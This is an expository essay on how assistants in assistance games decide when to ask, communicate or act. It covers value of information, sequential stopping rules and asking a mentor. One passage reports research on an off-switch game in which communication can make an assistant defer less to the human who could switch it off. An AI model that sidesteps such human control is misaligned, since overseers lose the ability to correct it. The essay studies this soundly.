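*Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* (Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis, 2006) models agents that communicate and act at the same time. On each turn, an agent chooses both a physical action and a message, which its teammates receive on the next turn. An agent that needs to hear from a teammate before its first move therefore has to wait a turn.

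Other models put the message elsewhere in the turn, which affects whether agents can finish communicating before they act. Pynadath and Tambe's agents talk before each action. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, agents act, observe the result and then send a message, which arrives instantly. That order does no harm there, because the agents know the starting state and have nothing to report before they act. In an assistance game with the same order, the robot would have to take its first action without hearing anything about θ, unless the rules let it do nothing. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes a related model in which agents sometimes can't communicate. It offers a proof that the two models are equivalent, so a designer can represent a channel that is sometimes closed as one that is always open but carries a penalty for using it.

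### News that arrives during the task

Free messages alone do not make it optimal to finish communicating before acting. Under the best policy in Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, team members never stop communicating, because they keep making new observations. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* likewise notes that agents benefit most from constant communication if messages are free and reveal the whole state. The players in an assistance game can stop after one message only because they have nothing to share besides θ.

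If θ changes, the human has to speak again. In the repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, she may have a different preference in every round, so the assistant learns little about what to do in the tenth round from her description of her preference in the first.

Sometimes the players must act before they have anything to say. In an example from Spaan and colleagues, two agents have to meet in one of two places. Meeting in "heaven" earns a reward and meeting in "hell" brings an equal penalty, but neither agent knows which place is which. An agent can find out by visiting a priest. Suppose the reward is 10, each visit subtracts 2 and each message subtracts 1. If both agents visit, they earn 10 − 4 = 6. If one visits and tells the other, they earn 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. If a message subtracts 3 instead, the second plan earns only 5, and both should visit. Even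 if messages subtracted nothing, an agent would have to visit first, because until then neither has anything to report. A human who doesn't yet know her own goal may also have to try things out before she can describe it.

The assistant may also have information that the human lacks. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. In one example, a human looks up which versions of a software package she can install, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of her system. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from her list. Hiding entries interferes with what she sees, but here it's the only way the assistant can tell her which versions are compatible.

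Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has a free channel wide enough for everything it observes, some optimal pair never needs such interference. In the proof, the assistant again reports everything, and the human works out how the assistant would have acted under the old policy. With a free channel in both directions, the human doesn't need to distort her choices to send a signal either. These theorems show that the players don't need to use other actions as messages, but they don't show that all the messages can come at the start. In the proof for the assistant's channel, the assistant reports its observations at every step.

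Emmons and colleagues doubt that free communication channels will eliminate the problem in practice. They expect that humans and assistants will sometimes fail to understand each other, and communicating takes people time and effort.

A free channel can also be too narrow to carry everything worth saying. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an assistant that can either defer to a human, who may switch it off, or go ahead without her. Each makes private observations, and then both send one free message at the same time before they act. A limited channel like this can make the assistant defer less, even though it no longer has to bypass the human to convey what it knows. For instance, if the human can send part of what she knows, the assistant may know enough to decide without her. The channel can't reduce the best achievable reward, because the players could always ignore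 it. But the exchange argument concerns only that reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the human will stay in charge if the players talk first.

### Players who do not share a code

An opening message is useful only if the assistant interprets it correctly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives one pair of algorithms for players who start without a common language and another for players who have agreed on a code beforehand. It bounds the regret of each pair, defined here as the amount by which the players' reward falls short of about 63% of the best fixed policy pair's reward. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Without a code, regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4). The code assigns an assistant policy to each sequence of human actions, so when the human changes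 her own policy, she can tell the assistant which policy to switch to, and it doesn't have to find one by trial and error. This reduces the bound to about *T*^(1/2).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds after 10,000 rounds are 0.1 per round without a code and 0.01 with one, where each round's reward is between 0 and 1. This difference is how much a code improves the bound with these particular methods. It is an open question whether players without a code could match the lower figure using other methods.

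Even a partner who understands a message may not act on it as expected. Frieder, Lin and Kraus (2012), in *Agent-human Coordination with Communication Costs under Uncertainty*, point out that sharing all information is optimal only if communication is free and everyone follows the same joint policy, which they think is hardly ever the case in real settings. Their agent predicted its partner's actions with a neural network based on the play of 445 people, then looked for the observations that would most improve the team's score if shared.

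With human partners, the agent scored 52.84 on a standard coordination task, compared with 17.5 for an earlier agent designed for teams of machines and 27.18 for pairs of people. This supports modelling the partner before deciding what to say. It is weaker evidence about how much to say, because the two agents differed both in how they predicted their partners and in how they chose their messages.

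### A first move that names the goal

The players can sometimes do without a free channel, if the human can reveal the goal through her first physical action without losing any reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, and the robot sees where it goes before placing the last one.

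Suppose the robot assumes that she builds as though she were alone. For shape A she would put her block at the side. For shape B she could do either, so she would choose the side half the time. If the robot starts out giving A a probability of 0.2 and sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks B is more likely and puts its block on top. If she wants A, she can't prevent the mistake, because putting her own block on top would also spoil the shape.

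But if she always starts on top when she wants B, she places the first block at the side only when she wants A. She loses nothing by starting on top, because the robot can add the side block that B still needs. A robot that expects her to build this way finishes the right shape every time, whatever probabilities it started with.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* generalises the example in a theorem with two main conditions. No first move can be best for more than one goal when the human takes the robot's reaction into account, and each best first move must belong to a plan that would be best if the robot already knew the goal. The pair then earns as much reward as a fully informed team. The result holds in the limit of perfectly rational players and requires the robot to know how the human picks her moves. The players don't have to agree in advance on which moves signal which goals, because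 both can work this out by starting from what an expert would do alone.

The robot does not need a separate communication phase in this game. It knows the goal before its first action, as it would after a free message, and by then the human has already laid a block.

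## How does an agent decide that it knows enough to act?

In the block game, the robot learns everything it needs from the human's first move. Real answers are often less reliable, and each one takes time and effort to get, so a robot that has heard one answer still has to decide whether to ask for another. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. At each point the robot can stop and take the best reward available, or spend more time and effort to continue and perhaps do better. Unless the rules end the communication phase, it lasts as long as continuing is worth more than stopping.

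Suppose a robot is making lunch. The human wants soup or a sandwich, and the robot gives soup a probability of 0.7 and the sandwich 0.3. The right dish is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and making either ends the game. The robot can first ask her which she wants, as often as it likes, but each question reduces the reward by *c*. She always tells the truth, but the kitchen is noisy and the robot sometimes mishears. It is equally likely to mishear either dish, and one mishearing doesn't make the next more likely. Because the players share a reward, *c* includes the human's effort in answering.

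### What an answer is worth

If the robot acts at once, it makes soup and earns 7 on average. If it asked and always heard the answer correctly, it would earn 10 before subtracting the penalty for asking. A perfect answer is therefore worth 3, which is the most any answer about lunch can be worth.

Now suppose the robot hears correctly 90% of the time. It hears "soup" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and its belief in soup then rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. It hears "sandwich" with probability 0.34, and its belief in the sandwich rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. Either way, it should make the dish it heard. It will be right 90% of the time and earn 9 on average, so the answer is worth 2.

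For answers that can be wrong, the value of information takes this form:

VOI(*b*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *b*) · maxₐ E[*R*(*a*; θ) | *b*, *o*] − maxₐ E[*R*(*a*; θ) | *b*].

Here *b* is the robot's current belief, *o* is an answer it might hear and *a* is an action it might then take. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace the idea to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) and to a 1961 textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. (They use the name for the first half of the formula alone, without the subtraction.)

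If the robot hears correctly only 60% of the time, "sandwich" lowers its belief in soup from 0.7 to 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61. Soup is still more likely, so the robot will make soup whatever it hears, for an average reward of 7. The answer is therefore worth nothing, even though it changes the robot's belief. With accuracy *q* and a probability *p* for soup, one answer is worth 10*q* − 10 · max(*p*, 1 − *p*) if that is positive, and otherwise 0.

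The value of an answer is never negative. The expected reward from each dish is a straight line when plotted against the belief *p* that the person wants soup, with 10*p* for soup and 10(1 − *p*) for the sandwich. The reward from the better dish follows whichever line is higher, which makes a V shape. An answer can move the belief up or down, but the weighted average of the possible new beliefs equals the current one. On a V-shaped curve, or any other convex one, the average height at the new beliefs is at least the height at the current belief. If the answer is 90% accurate, the belief in soup moves from 0.7 to either 0.95 or 0.21. The expected reward is then 9.55 or 7.94, with a weighted average of 9.

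That argument depends on the robot knowing how reliable its hearing is. If it thinks it hears correctly 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, it will follow the answer and earn 6, less than it would have earned without asking. The argument also depends on the robot choosing the best action from the same set before and after hearing the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider an assistant that instead generates *K* candidate actions after each answer and takes the best of them. If each candidate independently has at most a probability δ of being more than ε worse than the true best action, the expected shortfall is at most ε + (*D* − ε)δᴷ, where *D* is the range of possible rewards. With *D* = 10, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and three candidates, that is about 0.58. If an answer would raise a perfect chooser's expected reward by more than this, it will also raise the assistant's, before subtracting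 the penalty for asking.

### Comparing asking with acting

The value of one answer does not settle whether to ask, because the robot may be able to ask again afterwards. Let *V*(*b*) be the most that the robot can expect to earn from belief *b* onwards if it stops at the best time. Then

*V*(*b*) = max{ maxₐ E[*R*(*a*; θ) | *b*], −*c* + Σₒ P(*o* | *b*) · *V*(*b*ₒ) },

where *b*ₒ is the belief after hearing *o*. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning over several steps. The first term is the reward for acting now. The second is the reward for asking once and then doing whatever is best, which might be to ask again.

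If each question reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot that hears correctly 90% of the time should start cooking when it hears "soup". It is then 95% sure, and another question would add less than 0.5 to its expected reward. If it hears "sandwich", making one immediately has an expected reward of 7.94. Asking again and following the new answer has an expected reward of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so the robot should ask again. If it hears "sandwich" a second time, its belief in the sandwich rises to 0.97 and it makes one. If it hears "soup" instead, the two answers cancel and its belief in soup returns to its starting value of 0.7.

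The robot therefore stops after one answer with probability 0.66 and after two with probability 0.25, and otherwise starts again. On average it asks 1.47 questions and makes the right dish 95.9% of the time, for a net reward of 8.86, compared with 8.5 if it asked exactly one question.

A robot whose belief has returned to 0.7 should ask again even though it has already asked two questions, because the best choice depends only on its current belief.

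If the robot can choose among several questions, the second term of the equation becomes the best value over all of them. In *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff treats this choice as the general problem for an experimenter who learns as the data come in. He considers the decision whether to repeat one given experiment a special and "slightly degenerate" case.

### Why the robot asks within a band of beliefs

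In the lunch example, if every question carries the same penalty and the robot can ask any number of them, the best rule has two thresholds. The robot asks while its estimate of the probability that the person wants soup is between them, makes a sandwich if the estimate falls to the lower one, and makes soup if it rises to the upper one.

The reason is again the shape of the curve. If the robot is certain of the dish, asking reduces its reward by *c* and changes nothing, so it should act. *V* lies on the straight line 10*p* at every belief where the robot should make soup immediately, and above the line everywhere else. *V* is convex, like the V-shaped reward from acting, so it can touch the line only along one unbroken stretch, which includes *p* = 1. The beliefs at which the robot should immediately make a sandwich likewise form one stretch, which includes *p* = 0. Any beliefs left over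 lie between the two stretches and make up the band in which it asks. If *c* is too large, no beliefs are left over and the robot never asks.

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) characterises the best rule for choosing between stopping to act and continuing to sample, for very general costs and observations. It also explicitly solves the case of two actions and a constant cost per observation. If the robot hears perfectly, the thresholds are easy to find because one answer removes all its uncertainty. The robot should ask if *p* is between *c*/10 and 1 − *c*/10. At a cost of 1, it asks when its belief in soup is between 0.1 and 0.9.

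With noisy answers, the robot only needs to track how far one answer is ahead of the other, because each "soup" multiplies the odds on soup by *q*/(1 − *q*) and each "sandwich" divides them by the same factor. That factor is 9 at 90% accuracy and 1.5 at 60%. In the example above, the robot stops when "soup" is one ahead or "sandwich" is two ahead. "Sandwich" needs the bigger lead because the robot initially gave sandwich a lower probability.

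Statisticians call this procedure the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester computes how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and keeps sampling while that ratio stays between two fixed bounds. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds gives the current odds, so bounds on the ratio are also bounds on the tester's belief. According to a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered the problem as analysts in the US government's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War, and Wald learned of it from them.

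*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) supports the use of two thresholds without relying on the prior of 0.7 or the reward of 10. It proves that no test with error rates at least as low under each of two hypotheses needs fewer observations on average than the two-threshold test, whichever hypothesis is true. A designer who doesn't know what penalty to assign to a wrong lunch could therefore choose tolerable error rates and still want a two-threshold rule. The theorem covers only two precisely specified hypotheses, though. With three or more possible goals, the belief is no longer a single number. The convexity argument still gives every action one connected region of beliefs in which to stop, but the borders are much harder to work out.

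The stopping rule determines when the robot acts, but it doesn't change which action is best given the answers the robot has heard. Parmigiani (2012) explains in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that the stopping rule contributes the same factor to the probability of the data under every hypothesis, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. A robot that has heard "sandwich" twice should make the same lunch whether it had planned to ask twice or stopped because it reached a threshold. This requires the decision to stop to depend only on the answers so far. If the human is more likely to end the conversation when she wants soup, her ending it is also evidence that she wants soup.

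### Answers that are useful only together

At 60% accuracy, two answers are worth nothing, just as one was. If the robot hears "sandwich" twice, its belief in soup falls to 0.112/0.220, or about 0.51, and it still makes soup. A third "sandwich" lowers that belief to 0.41, so the robot switches to the sandwich, which raises its expected reward from 4.09 to 5.91. The robot hears "sandwich" three times in a row with probability 0.11, so being able to ask for up to three answers is worth 0.2.

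If the robot can ask at most three questions, it can stop at the first answer of "soup", because no later answers could change its plan. It always asks the first question, asks the second with probability 0.46 and the third with probability 0.22, for an average of 1.68 questions. Asking is worthwhile if the penalty per question is less than 0.2/1.68, or about 0.12.

The Bellman equation finds this by working backwards. Say each question costs 0.1.

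- After two "sandwich" answers, acting earns 5.09. A third question earns 6 − 0.1 = 5.9, so the robot should ask it.
- After one "sandwich", acting earns 6.09, while asking earns 6.37 because of what the third question might add.
- At the start, acting earns 7 and asking earns 7.03.

A robot that looks only one step ahead compares acting now with asking one question and then acting. At the start, asking gives an expected reward of 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, which is less than the 7 it expects from making soup immediately, so it makes soup. However small the penalty for asking, this robot never asks, because a single answer has no value at this belief. A robot that considers asking two questions in a row makes the same mistake.

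The limit of three questions also makes asking less worthwhile. Without it, asking is worthwhile up to a cost of about 0.18. At a cost of 0.15, for instance, a robot limited to three questions should cook at once, while one without the limit should ask until "soup" is one ahead or "sandwich" is five ahead.

The difference between the two kinds of planning shows up in the width of the band. For a robot that hears correctly 60% of the time and can ask without limit, these are the beliefs in soup at which it asks:

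| Cost of a question | Looking one step ahead | Full planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.405 to 0.595 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 0.15 | 0.415 to 0.585 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.32 to 0.68 |

The one-step band hardly changes as the cost of a question falls, because the robot plans to ask only once however low the cost is. The two bands are closer together when answers are more accurate. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 0.5, the one-step robot asks when its belief is between 0.15 and 0.85, and the full planner asks when its belief is between 0.08 and 0.92. Starting from a belief of 0.7, they happen to behave identically.

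When the one-step robot errs, it always stops asking too early. Whenever it asks, the full planner would ask too, because asking once and then acting is among the plans the full planner considers. This assumes that acting ends the task. If the robot could start work and ask later, asking now might be premature. REVOIR, the language-model assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also looks one step ahead, and they acknowledge that this makes it short-sighted.

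### Uncertainty and value

A common alternative is to ask until the robot's uncertainty is low enough, without calculating rewards. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(θ) log₂ *b*(θ),

which is 0 if the robot is certain and 1 bit if it gives two goals equal odds. At 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.88 bits. The answer that the robot hears correctly 60% of the time lowers it by 0.02 bits on average, even though the answer is worth nothing to the cook.

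The error can be much larger if the goal has several parts. Suppose the human is equally likely to eat in the kitchen or at her desk, and will carry the plate herself. The robot now hears perfectly, and each question reduces the reward by 1. Asking where she will eat would remove one bit of uncertainty and asking about the dish would remove 0.88, so a robot that picks the question with the largest expected fall in entropy first asks where she will eat. This question lowers the reward without any benefit, because the answer can't affect what the robot cooks. If the robot keeps asking until less than half a bit of uncertainty is left, it then asks about the dish too and finishes with 10 − 2 = 8. A robot that compares values asks only about the dish and finishes with 9. If there is time for only one question, the entropy-minimising robot finishes with 6, less than if it had asked nothing.

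Measuring only the entropy of the dish would fix this case, but entropy also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the robot is 95% sure of soup, which leaves 0.29 bits. If the wrong dish is worth 0, a perfect answer is worth 0.5. If the wrong dish loses 100, perhaps because of an allergy, the same answer is worth 5.5. The belief and its entropy are the same in both cases, so with any fixed entropy threshold the robot would ask in both or in neither.

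DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, allows for many measures of uncertainty besides entropy. He argues that the choice should typically depend on how the experimenter will use the knowledge, and that when the actions and their losses are known, the measure should presumably come from those losses. In the original lunch example, the natural candidate is the reward the robot expects to lose by not knowing the dish, which is 3 at the start. The 90% answer reduces this expected loss to 1 on average and the 60% answer leaves it at 3, so the information in each answer, measured this way, equals the answer's value.

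Entropy is the right measure when the agent's task is to forecast the human's goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that if one replaces the task reward with the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the true goal, the value of a free question becomes its expected reduction in entropy. Because this reward depends on the accuracy of the agent's probabilities, the agent should care where the human eats, even if it wouldn't need to know that to cook the meal.

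### Four ways of deciding when to stop

A designer can have the robot ask a fixed number of questions, ask until it is sure enough, look one step ahead, or plan in full. Starting from a belief of 0.7 in soup, with no limit on questions, the robot earns the following reward under each rule, after subtracting the penalty for asking. The average number of questions is in brackets.

| Rule | 60% accuracy, 0.1 per question | 90% accuracy, 0.5 per question |
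|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 7.00 (0) | 7.00 (0) |
| Ask one question | 6.90 (1) | 8.50 (1) |
| Ask three questions | 6.90 (3) | 8.22 (3) |
| Ask until 95% sure | 6.33 (33.0) | 8.86 (1.5) |
| Look one step ahead | 7.00 (0) | 8.86 (1.5) |
| Plan in full | 7.43 (9.5) | 8.86 (1.5) |

With the more accurate answers, every rule that reacts to what the robot hears does equally well here, and asking a fixed number of questions does only slightly worse. The rules differ more when the answers are less accurate. No fixed number of questions is then worth the penalty for asking them. Seven questions, for example, would raise the reward by 0.59 but carry a penalty of 0.70. The full planner does better because it stops as soon as, given the answers so far, another question isn't worth the penalty. It asks until "soup" is two ahead or "sandwich" is six ahead, and makes the right dish 84% of the time.

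The robot that waits until it is 95% sure makes the right dish 96% of the time, but it asks 33 questions first and would have done better to guess. With only two goals, an entropy threshold of 0.29 bits gives exactly the same behaviour. The best rule in this example is also a threshold, and a robot that stopped asking at 81% would match the full planner in both columns. But someone has to find that number, and it depends on the rewards and on the cost and accuracy of the answers. If each of the 60%-accurate answers cost 0.15 instead of 0.1, a robot that still stopped at 81% would earn 6.95, less than if it had never asked. The full planner would lower its threshold to 73% and earn 7.12.

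Full planning is practical here because a single number describes the belief. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call exact planning intractable for assistants that converse in ordinary language, where there is no complete list of possible goals or questions. A designer of such an assistant has to accept that it will sometimes stop asking too early or too late. Looking one step ahead adapts to the stakes without tuning, but misses questions that are useful only in combination. A tuned threshold can account for such questions, but only under the costs and rewards it was tuned for.

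## When should an agent act first and ask later?

The lunch robot in the noisy kitchen had only one chance to act, because making a dish ended the game. Most tasks take several steps, so an agent can do part of the work, ask a question and then do the rest. This can be better than asking first if questions reduce the reward or the human doesn't yet know her own goal. These are two of the ways the conditions for finishing all communication first can fail.

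### When the question may become unnecessary

Suppose the robot has to slice bread whether the human wants soup or a sandwich. Asking her which she wants lowers the reward by 1. While the robot slices, there is a 0.4 chance that she takes out a bowl or a plate and so reveals what she wants. If the robot asks before slicing, it loses 1 for certain. If it slices first, it needs to ask only when she has revealed nothing, so the expected loss falls to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

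Waiting loses nothing here because the bread suits both dishes. If the early work might be wrong, a later answer is worth less. Let *V* be the value of an immediate answer, *c* the penalty for asking, *m* the chance that waiting makes the question unnecessary, and *C* the share of *V* lost by waiting. Asking now gives *V* − *c*, and waiting gives (1 − *C*)*V* − (1 − *m*)*c*. The robot should therefore wait if *mc* is greater than *CV*. A perfect answer about lunch was worth 3, so with *c* = 1 and *m* = 0.4 the robot should wait only if waiting loses less than about 13% of the answer's value.

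*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can also be valuable because it changes what the agent is authorized to do. If a robot needs the human's consent to throw out the leftovers, it still has to ask, even if watching her has made it certain that she wants them thrown out.

How quickly an answer loses its value is partly an empirical matter. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave language-model agents 84 tasks with incomplete instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. Instead, the experimenters supplied it at a fixed point, measured as a percentage of the number of actions the same model took on average with complete instructions. These are some of the chances that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

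| Missing information arrives | Goal, tool-use tasks | Data source, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% about three quarters of that benefit was gone. These tasks were short and usually had one correct approach, so a wrong start wasted most of the run. Gulati and colleagues argue that information about data sources keeps its value until about halfway. Their figures only weakly support this, since the gain over never learning the source had already fallen from 0.13 to 0.03 by 30%.

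They also claim that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it, but in code repair, agents that learned the goal at the 90% mark still did much better than agents that never learned it. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences may be noise. The large ones suggest that no single deadline for questions suits every kind of task.

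### Looking for the answer while the question waits

An agent may also be able to find the answer without the human. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each handle a purchase for the same manager. An agent might not know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not appear in the records of earlier orders. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain it and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

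*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ).

Each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.30 on the first search, 0.21 on the second and 0.14 on the third. Suppose a search costs 0.15 and a question costs 1 and gets an immediate answer, with any delay included in both costs. Another search is worthwhile if it has more than a 15% chance of making the question unnecessary, so the agent should search up to twice before it asks. On average this costs 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.55 × 1, or about 0.81, compared with 1 for asking immediately.

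In the full model, the manager is only sometimes available, so a question may have to wait. The agent can keep searching in the meantime and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with no other work left can act optimally by using two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide when to search again and when to ask.

An agent that does have other work may do better to ask sooner. Say it has three periods of work that don't depend on the answer, such as collecting suppliers' prices, and the manager checks her messages in each period with probability ¼. If the agent finishes this work and then asks, the purchase takes 3 + 4 = 7 periods on average. If it asks first and works while it waits, the average falls to about 4.7 periods. The robot in the four rooms saved time in the same way, by listening while it walked.

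Asking early saves less when a question becomes unnecessary, because the agent has already sent the notification. If the notification costs 0.2, the manager's answer costs 0.8, and the agent has a 0.4 chance of withdrawing the question in time, asking early costs 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 on average. This is slightly more than the 0.6 for holding the question back, but the answer may arrive sooner.

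The cost of a question also depends on what else the manager has to answer. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately can always be optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that the agents know *p* and α and that every answer they find is correct. An agent that mistook an outdated delivery time for the current one would withdraw a question it still needed to ask.

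### When a mistake is cheap to correct

Suppose now that nothing will reveal the dish before the robot has to choose, but the robot can correct a mistake. Its best guess is wrong with probability 0.3, so the average penalty for guessing is 0.3 times the penalty for a correction. The robot should ask first only if the penalty for asking is smaller than that. Say the penalty for asking is 1. If the penalty for a correction is 2, the average penalty for guessing is 0.6, and the robot should start cooking. If the penalty for a correction is 10, the average rises to 3, and the robot should ask. The two policies are equally good when the penalty for a correction is about 3.3.

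The loss from a corrected mistake has to include wasted food, wasted time and the human's effort in pointing it out. She also has to notice the mistake. If she notices only half of the mistakes and an unnoticed one causes a loss of 10, the average loss from acting first is 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8. Asking is then better again, even though the loss from a corrected mistake is only 2.

*PACT* (2026), which covers robots that help people with a series of tasks, includes a method based on the same comparison. The method trains a classifier with one penalty for interrupting the human and another for making a mistake by not asking. The robot asks when the classifier's probability for "ask" is above the first penalty divided by the second. If the penalty for interrupting is 1, that threshold is 0.5 when the penalty for a mistake is 2, and 0.1 when it is 10. A 0.3 chance of error falls between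 the two, so the robot acts in the first case and asks in the second, as above. This works as a rule about risk only if the classifier's output is the chance of a mistake. The training doesn't ensure that, because in any one situation the expected penalty is lowest when the classifier gives "ask" a probability of either 0 or 1.

The robot can learn as much from a correction as from an answer. If the only dishes are soup and a sandwich, "not soup" means "sandwich". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant therefore counts the value of information from acting, as well as from asking, when users can correct it.

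If there are more dishes, the robot may need to ask after its first mistake. Say it gives soup a probability of 0.7 and each of three other dishes 0.1. A question costs 1 and always gets a correct answer, while each wrong dish costs 2 and tells the robot only that the dish was wrong. There are three sensible policies:

- Asking first costs 1.
- Guessing until the dish is right leads to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 mistakes on average, which cost 1.2.
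- Making soup, and asking only if that is wrong, costs 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9.

The last policy is the best. At the start, the robot is sure enough of soup that asking isn't worthwhile. If soup is wrong, three dishes are equally likely and another guess would probably be wrong too, so the robot should ask.

### When a mistake is permanent

This comparison is harder if the agent can't undo a mistake. A designer can still assign a value to a permanent loss, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know which actions would cause one, and it can't safely find out by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward. If nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, no learning method can guarantee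 a good result. The paper therefore gives the agent a mentor, who will show it on request what the mentor would do in the current situation. The mentor follows a fixed policy and doesn't adapt to what the agent believes, so this is not an assistance game in the full sense.

On each step, the agent picks a default action. It then looks through the earlier situations where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and finds the most similar one in which the mentor took that action. If that situation differs from the present one by more than a set amount ε, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the default action. A robot surgeon about to cut would therefore ask for help if the mentor had chosen to wait in every similar case, however many it had seen.

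The agent also asks the mentor at random moments to improve its default choices. If the situation is familiar, it takes the default action anyway and uses the answer only for later learning.

The proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the difference between the two situations. A wrong default action in a familiar situation therefore adds a risk of at most *L*ε. The random questions limit how many wrong defaults the agent is likely to choose, and multiplying that limit by *L*ε bounds the total added risk.

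Plaut and colleagues measure regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same place. They prove that over *T* steps the regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than *T*. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks less and less often. The agent may still not perform as well as possible, since the mentor may make mistakes.

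If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, both bounds grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). That power is ¾ when *n* is 1 and about 0.95 when *n* is 10. In a run of a million steps, the algorithm in the proof asks its random questions on about 3% of steps when *n* is 1 and about 53% when *n* is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that growth is "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to judge perfectly how similar situations are, which is an unsolved problem in machine learning.

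Plaut and colleagues treat questions and regret as separate quantities in their theorem because they see no clear way to weigh one against the other. The theorem shows that an agent can avoid most permanent mistakes without asking questions forever, but not whether a particular question is worth the mentor's time.

### When one action suits several goals

An agent that can't ask yet, or for which asking is too costly, doesn't have to choose between standing still and betting on one goal. Suppose that the lunch robot will learn the dish after its first step. It can start the soup, start the sandwich or wash vegetables that would go into either. The lunch is then worth:

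| First step | She wants soup | She wants a sandwich | Average if soup has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the soup | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Start the sandwich | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Wash the vegetables | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

For a robot that doesn't know which dish to make, the best first step is to wash the vegetables, even though each dish has a better first step of its own. A robot that predicted the dish and took the best first step for it would never start by washing the vegetables. Starting the soup is better only when the probability of soup is above 5/6. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of problem a delayed specification assistance game.

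Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, tested this kind of planning with 28 people. Each person sat across a table from a robot with four gift boxes between them. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped each one, in any order. The two could not comfortably work on the same box at once, so the robot had to pick a box that the person wasn't about to use. It used the person's arm movement to estimate which box they would use next.

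Everyone worked with three versions of the robot:

- One stamped the boxes in a random order that it fixed in advance.
- One waited until it was at least 50% confident which box the person was heading for, chose another box and went through with it. Pellegrinelli and colleagues call this method predict-then-act.
- One weighed its possible movements by the probability of each box and kept adjusting its path as the person moved.

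Waiting for a prediction can waste time. Suppose the person is reaching to the left, and the robot gives each of the two boxes on the left a probability of 0.45 and each of the two on the right 0.05. The predict-then-act robot keeps waiting because no box has reached 0.5. A robot that plans over all four boxes can start on the far right one, which is safe with probability 0.95.

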